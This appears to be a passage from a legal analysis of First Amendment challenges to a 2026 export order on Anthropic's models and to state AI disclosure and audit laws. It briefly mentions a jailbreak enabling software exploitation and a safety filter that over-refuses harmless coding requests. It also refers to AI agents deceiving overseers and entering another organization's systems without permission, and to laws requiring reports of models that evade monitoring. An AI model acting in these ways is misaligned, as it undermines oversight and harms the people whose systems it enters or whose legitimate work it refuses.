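A court would probably treat the order as content-neutral. It distinguished users by nationality and did not mention topics, and the reported fear was about breaking into computers. A challenger could point out that Anthropic got Fable 5 back after training a new filter, which blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Unlike TikTok, Anthropic escaped the restriction by changing what its product would output, which makes the order look more content-based. But the requests were for finding and exploiting software flaws, where the danger comes largely from what the code does, so intermediate scrutiny still seems more likely.

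Courts would accept that keeping a powerful hacking tool from hostile intelligence services is an important interest, but the government would have more trouble showing that the danger was real and that the order reduced it. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, foreign spies could have obtained the same help from several other models that stayed online, at least one of them Chinese. In that case, the order would have done little except remove the chance of a worse jailbreak, and the government disclosed no evidence about how likely that was. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

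The order was also much broader than the stated fear. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to every foreigner, including Legion's Canadians and the foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. The reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, yet the order also shut down Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to chosen partners. A narrower order could have named the hostile countries or given Anthropic a few days to set up nationality checks.

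But the government says it first tried a milder measure by asking Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it voluntarily, and that Amodei refused. If that is true, the new filter is weaker proof that a less restrictive alternative existed, because Anthropic built it only after the order. A judge would want to know whether Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or only refused to withdraw the model before seeing the evidence, and the two sides' accounts differ on this.

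On the public record alone, the government would probably lose. It could still win if the NSA's unpublished review showed that the jailbreak led to something more serious than Anthropic says.

### An executive order without findings

The government would try to make up for the gap in its evidence by asking for deference, as it did in *Holder* and the TikTok case. In both cases, Congress had considered the particular danger and passed a law about it. But in 2018 Congress gave Commerce a general power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used that power before June 12, according to an export control expert consulted by Reuters.

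The statute sets out a process for identifying such technologies that includes consultation among agencies and public notice. On June 18, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they also asked what facts showed an unacceptable risk, who had evaluated the model, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. A judge would need the same answers before deferring. Lutnick could argue that the power to impose interim controls let him act first. That would make sense in an emergency, but it would not explain why he published no reasons in the next 18 days.

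The Supreme Court has deferred to presidents acting without a new statute, but usually after they explained their reasons. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it upheld limits on entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities, and Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that the president's proclamation described a worldwide review in detail. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Roberts wrote for the Court that it could not accept the Commerce Secretary's contrived explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. That ruling relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, so it doesn't apply directly to export controls, but it suggests that a court will compare an official's stated reason with the rest of the record.

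Lutnick had good reason to keep the details of the jailbreak secret, since publishing them could have taught it to attackers. But he could have stated publicly how serious the weakness was and which abilities it exposed, and shown a judge the rest in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce regularly sends confidential licence letters to individual firms, mostly about chips going to China. Those letters affect a firm's dealings with particular foreign buyers, whereas this one took a service away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, who had no chance to object.

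The open-ended licence requirement would face a separate problem if a court found that it burdened speech, because even a neutral permit scheme must give officials definite standards. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A challenger would quote that to argue that a licensing system existed in practice.

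### The Pentagon's security reason

Judges in the TikTok case did not doubt that officials sincerely feared China, but a judge in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did doubt the officials' sincerity. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might let an enemy sabotage military systems.

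Anthropic sued in March. According to Beck's summary of the complaint, the company claimed that the Pentagon had ignored the procedure Congress required, punished the company for its views and denied it due process. Anthropic also challenged other agencies' decisions to cancel its contracts. The same day, it separately petitioned the D.C. Circuit to review the Pentagon's determination.

The federal district judge granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on nearly all its claims. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers, but found that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment and that Anthropic had not received the process the Fifth Amendment requires. The judge also found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's designation violated the procurement statute and was arbitrary. The ruling cited, among other things, the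 use of Anthropic's Mythos model in a range of sensitive settings, which the judge thought was inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its own software.

This was one trial court's decision, so it does not bind other judges, and it did not decide the D.C. Circuit petition. But a judge reviewing an export order could use the same method, first asking whether officials acted as if they believed the danger was real, and then whether the danger justifies the restriction.

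A challenger to the June order would have some evidence of pretext. Commerce did not restrict comparable models, and an administration official told Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us". But there is more evidence of genuine concern than in the Pentagon case. The warnings came from outside the government, first from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with a financial interest in keeping its models online. The administration did not single out Anthropic entirely, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. Officials also lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, which they would have had little reason to do if their aim was to punish the company.

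To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must also show under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977) that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and the government still wins if it would have done the same anyway. Anthropic's public stand on surveillance and weapons was clearly speech, but its refusal to withdraw a product on June 12 probably was not. The government would say it reacted only to the refusal.

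In September Lutnick told a reporter that the administration now trusted Anthropic, which had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). He may have meant the safeguards, but a lawyer for the next company to receive such a letter would argue that he meant Anthropic's obedience.

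## xAI v. Bonta and the state disclosure and audit laws

The export order on Anthropic's models restricted who could use them. The AI safety laws that states have passed are mostly milder and require developers to publish information. These laws still raise a First Amendment problem, because freedom of speech includes the freedom to say nothing. xAI's Ninth Circuit challenge to a California law on training data is the case most likely to show how much a state must prove before it can require such publication.

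### Three tests for compelled disclosure

A law that makes someone deliver a particular message is normally content-based, so it gets strict scrutiny. The main exception is commercial speech, roughly what sellers tell customers, for which the Supreme Court has two tests that are easier for a law to pass.

*Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) set an intermediate scrutiny test for restrictions on commercial speech. New York had barred an electric utility from running advertisements that encouraged people to use more power. The Court struck down the ban, holding that a restriction on truthful commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Later decisions relaxed the last requirement to a reasonable fit between the restriction and the interest.

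*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a lenient standard for some disclosure requirements. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him partly because the ad did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court upheld that part of the discipline because an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts from customers. A state may therefore require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

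*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) limited the lenient *Zauderer* test. California required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court held 5–4 that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. A second notice required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no medical license. The majority rejected it even under *Zauderer*, because California had not shown a harm that was "potentially real not purely hypothetical" and because the burden was heavy, with some centers having to print the notice in as many as 13 languages.

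That phrase sets the lowest standard of proof in any of these tests, much easier to meet than *Brown*'s "actual problem". A state defending an AI disclosure law could meet it by citing only the breach of Hugging Face. The state's difficulty would be getting a court to apply *Zauderer*.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three views among judges of when *Zauderer* applies. Some apply it to any required commercial disclosure that is factual and uncontroversial. Others treat it as a narrow exception to *Central Hudson*. A minority would confine it to correcting misleading advertisements, which would exclude most safety disclosures.

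### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to systems released since 2022. It has no enforcement provision, so the state would probably sue under its unfair competition law.

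xAI sued on December 29, 2025. Its request for an injunction, xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), made three claims. The company argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and that forced publication takes its property without compensation. It called the law unconstitutionally vague. And it argued that the law compels speech on the basis of content and viewpoint, so it must pass strict scrutiny. As a fallback, xAI said the law would fail any test, because customers care how a model performs and only rivals would study its datasets.

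OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their training data summaries. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that these were quite general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts them as sufficient, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would require it to reveal secrets.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. He first found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between competing models. xAI had cited a passage about biased data as evidence that California's real aim was to influence model outputs, but the passage gave the views of a supporter, the California Labor Federation, and the statute requires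 no disclosure about bias.

He then applied *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had seldom used the more lenient *Zauderer* test outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, but he did not consider that possibility enough for an injunction.

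Bernal's last step is open to criticism. He wrote that the state must establish that the law directly advances its interest, but he ruled against xAI because he had too little information. If the state bears the burden, a thin record should count against the state, as it did in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*. A judge who applied that rule strictly could accept all of Bernal's other conclusions and still grant the injunction. California's defense against this is that its interest in informing customers is easy to understand without studies.

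The other two claims also failed at this stage. Bernal thought the statute's list of topics made it clear enough, and he faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry instead of explaining what was secret about its own data (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)).

### The appeal

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied that facts which help people pick a product are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

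A nonprofit and 28 scholars and civil society groups supported the state in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). According to the brief, xAI argues that commercial speech only covers speech proposing a sale. The groups answer that the Supreme Court has said commercial speech is "usually" defined that way, and that xAI left out the word "usually". xAI also argues that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The groups reply that drug companies don't want to list side effects either. These answers seem right, because xAI's narrow definition would cast doubt on ingredient lists and safety warnings as well as AB 2013.

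xAI's attempt to distinguish a recent ruling on drug prices is more interesting. In that case, manufacturers reported to a state agency, while AB 2013 makes developers publish on their own websites. If the judges think this difference matters, a duty to report AI incidents to an agency will be safer than a duty to publish a risk assessment.

The groups ask for *Zauderer* review. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization, also asks for a relaxed standard in its brief, arguing that accurate information about products serves the people who receive it (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Support from a group that usually opposes speech regulation should help California, but it doesn't affect whether a risk assessment counts as accurate information.

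Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the case on November 18. They appeared skeptical of xAI and cited the circuit's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

### The Ninth Circuit's record on disclosure laws

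The circuit has decided many such cases, with mixed results.

| Case | What companies had to disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019) | That a phone carried in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines | Allowed |
| *Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) | That the weedkiller glyphosate is known to cause cancer | Blocked |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | How an online service might expose children to harm | Blocked |
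| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | How a social media platform handles hate speech, misinformation and similar topics | Blocked |
| *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) | Information about drug prices | Allowed |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | Emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy | Allowed |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | Indirect emissions, and climate-related financial risks | Blocked |

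*X Corp.* arose from California's AB 587, which required large social media companies to report to the state on their content moderation. The judges suggested that a state could require platforms to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. But AB 587 made companies explain their policies in categories the state had chosen, such as racism and radicalization, and the judges thought this forced companies to reveal opinions on controversial subjects. They held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

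*NetChoice* is closer to AI safety. The California law in that case required online services likely to be used by children to assess the risks their products posed to children and plan how to reduce them. The state could demand the assessments but could not publish them. The Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny, because the law made businesses give opinions on which content might harm children and then act on those opinions. It suggested less restrictive alternatives, such as encouraging voluntary filters and enforcing existing criminal laws. Keeping a risk assessment confidential therefore doesn't by itself exempt a law from First Amendment scrutiny, although it reduces the burden on the company.

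The drug-price ruling reached the opposite result. Oregon made manufacturers report pricing information to an agency, which published whatever was not a trade secret. The judges treated the reports as commercial speech because the reports conveyed economic facts about a product and had no independent expressive meaning. An application to the Supreme Court was still pending in July 2026, so the precedent may not be secure.

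The climate ruling came on November 9, 2026, nine days before xAI's argument. The Legal 500's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the court let California enforce SB 253's requirement that companies report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court found that SB 253's duty to report other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers, was likely unconstitutional. It found the same of SB 261, which required large companies to publish a report on their climate-related risks and steps to reduce them (Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025)). At the argument in January, the judges explored the difference between standardized factual data and a narrative that depends on judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026), and the ruling fits that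 distinction.

A training-data summary looks more like the emissions figures the judges allowed, while a published assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the reports they blocked. California could therefore win against xAI on reasoning that makes its own SB 53 harder to defend.

### What the three safety laws require

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and impose similar duties to publish. New York's RAISE Act has comparable requirements. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. The law firm Akerman expected it to become the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers.

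| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

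Under SB 315, a safety framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that lists the model's intended uses, languages and output types and summarizes the developer's catastrophic-risk assessment. SB 53 requires much the same of large developers and lets them redact trade secrets.

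The intended uses and languages listed in a transparency report are plain facts about a product, and customers want them. A requirement to disclose them should survive any test a court is likely to apply.

The safety framework is harder to classify. A company's description of a policy it already has is factual, and *X Corp.* does not foreclose requiring that description. But the state has chosen the topics, and a developer with no opinion on what makes a capability dangerous would have to form one. Legislators could reduce this problem by separating the duty to have a plan for preventing certain harms, which regulates conduct, from the duty to publish that plan as written. A court could then treat the published plan as a report of an existing fact, although a challenger would answer that the state had required the plan in order to have it published.

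Incident reports are the most factual part of these laws because they describe events, and they go to officials instead of the public. But one of the categories in SB 315 requires judgment. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Most of the other categories apply only if someone has been hurt. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would fall under SB 315 only if the agents' deception met that vague standard. A state that relied on the breach to justify its reporting duty would have to explain why the duty might not cover it. Requiring a report whenever an agent enters another organization's systems without permission would fit the evidence better and leave less room for argument.

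### Whether a catastrophic-risk assessment is uncontroversial

To get *Zauderer* review, a state would have to show that the summary of a risk assessment is both factual and uncontroversial. Ninth Circuit judges have read "uncontroversial" in two ways. In the phone case, a disclosure was controversial only if it made a company take sides in a heated political dispute. In the glyphosate case, disagreement among scientists also counted. California had based its warning on an international agency's view that glyphosate probably causes cancer, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and others disagreed.

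The size of catastrophic AI risk is controversial in the scientific sense, since experts still disagree about it. People can agree that a company should have a plan and still disagree about how likely a disaster is, which a summary of a risk assessment has to address. Akerman misses this distinction in suggesting that SB 315 avoids the problem in *X Corp.* because no one seems to dispute the importance of having a policy on catastrophic risks.

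The state's better argument is that the developer writes the assessment. Glyphosate sellers had to print a conclusion they thought false, and the pregnancy clinics had to advertise a service they opposed. Under SB 53, a developer that considers the danger negligible can publish that opinion if it does so in good faith. The report is then a factual account of what the company tested and concluded, even if the conclusion is debatable. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a securities rule that made companies disclose their reasons for buying back their own shares, which, like a risk assessment, reveals a company's thinking.

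In *NetChoice*, too, businesses wrote their own assessments and were free to conclude that the risk was low, so the state would have to distinguish that case by its subject. The California children's law made companies judge lawful content, such as whether an article might harm a young reader, and the judges saw a danger of censorship by proxy. SB 53 is about weapons, crimes and systems that escape control, and a company that assesses whether an agent could break into a power grid isn't judging anyone's ideas.

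That distinction is weaker for biological weapons, where the assessment has to consider what a model would tell people. The climate ruling adds another difficulty. A weapons assessment depends on what unknown users might do, just as indirect emissions depend on what suppliers and customers do. If the judges objected to making companies estimate other people's behavior, the objection would apply here too.

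A state can reduce the risk by requiring developers to publish which tests they ran, what the scores were and whether outsiders took part, without requiring them to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe. A list of tests and scores looks much more like an emissions figure than such an estimate does. Readers would lose the company's own interpretation, which is often the most useful part, unless the developer chose to explain its scores.

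### Commercial speech, interest and burden

Even an uncontroversial statement qualifies for the easier tests only if it is commercial speech. California can argue that training-data summaries help customers choose. That argument is harder to make for disclosures about catastrophic risk, because most of the people a pathogen would kill are not the developer's customers, and a person who wants homework help gets the same help even if the model also helps a terrorist.

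Courts have sometimes upheld disclosure requirements that protect people other than the buyer. Vermont required makers of fluorescent lamps and other products containing mercury to label them and explain how to dispose of them safely. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York upheld the requirement under *Zauderer*, although its main purpose was to keep mercury out of the environment. An appeal over New York's RAISE Act would go to the same court, so the precedent is especially relevant there. A state could also argue that businesses buying access to a model care about its security, because an agent that escapes its limits could damage their systems.

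Illinois falls under a different appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, which has been less willing to uphold labels that contain a judgment. In 2006 it struck down an Illinois law requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games needed one was a matter of opinion. SB 315 differs in that the developer, not the state, forms the opinion.

If the assessment is commercial speech but too controversial for *Zauderer*, a court would probably apply *Central Hudson*. The state would have to show that publication directly advances its interest. As under *Brown*, this is easier if the stated interest is finding out what dangers developers know about. *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (Weld, 2026) reports that California's brief in xAI's case took a similar approach, defending the state's interest as transparency for the public. This is also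 risky, because Judge Bernal noted that satisfying curiosity is usually not enough. A safety law would need a purpose beyond openness, such as letting outside researchers check a developer's tests before hospitals and power companies adopt its model.

The burden on speech seems light because leading developers already publish long accounts of their safety tests. The groups supporting California cite recent examples from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI itself. But the threat of a fine for misleading statements could make companies less candid, since a lawyer would cut any sentence that might later look wrong. SB 315 also penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise very little. A challenger could argue that the law therefore works against its own purpose. Legislators could respond by requiring frameworks to cover certain topics,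 but a more detailed list would make the law look more like AB 587.

Under strict scrutiny, the state's position would be much weaker. A developer could propose confidential reports to an agency as a less restrictive alternative, and the state would have to prove that public reports achieve something confidential ones can't. The state could point to errors that independent researchers have sometimes found in published evaluations, as they did with the novice laboratory trial. But a state can claim little of the deference that the federal government got in *Holder*, so the outcome would depend on how many such examples it could find.

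### Whether an audit compels speech

SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor can't share a financial interest with the developer and must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. A court would probably apply rational-basis review to this part of the law, because hiring an auditor and opening files is conduct rather than speech. Banks, restaurants and listed companies also submit to inspections, and few people think this threatens their freedom of speech. A developer might have better objections under other parts of the Constitution, such as the limits on searches and the protection of trade secrets.

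The speech problem comes from the requirement to publish the audit's results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send copies to the state's attorney general and emergency agency. The company therefore has to publish someone else's criticism of it. Much of that criticism would be factual, for example that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. Whether the company has "substantially" complied with its framework is more of a judgment, but the auditor is applying a standard the developer wrote, not the state's opinion about AI. Securities regulators similarly require companies to publish their auditors' opinions.

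Illinois could avoid most of this by publishing the reports itself, as Oregon does with drug prices. The developer would send documents to an agency, and the state would be the speaker. The law would still compel the developer to report, but Ninth Circuit judges have found such reporting easier to accept when it is factual. A court would also have little reason to strike down the audit along with the website requirement.

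Two trade groups have objected to the audits on practical grounds. The Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that Illinois lacks standards and qualified evaluators, and TechNet said that auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions (Akerman). These objections would matter under *Central Hudson*, because an audit without agreed standards may not directly advance safety. They would hardly matter under rational-basis review, since a legislature may reasonably expect auditors to develop standards before 2028.

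### Whether anyone has challenged the safety laws

No company appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in July 2026, reported no direct challenge to any of them and treated xAI's case as the main threat. Akerman did not expect courts to consider SB 315 seriously before mid-to-late 2027.

The reach of the xAI ruling will depend on its reasoning. A decision based on trade secrets would have little effect on SB 53, which allows redactions. If the judges held that only proposals for a sale count as commercial speech, most of the publication requirements in all three laws would need to pass strict scrutiny, at least in the western states. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the nonprofit that filed the brief, told Transformer that he expected California to win. If it wins under *Central Hudson*, though, states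 will have to defend every disclosure law with evidence about what the disclosures achieve, most of which they wouldn't need under *Zauderer*.

The first direct challenge may also be slow to arrive because the most likely plaintiffs have weak reasons to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout the legislative process. xAI published its own frontier safety framework on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013 and two days before SB 53 took effect. It would therefore have trouble persuading a judge that publishing one causes irreparable harm. A trade association, or a newer developer that has never published its safety tests, would make a better plaintiff.
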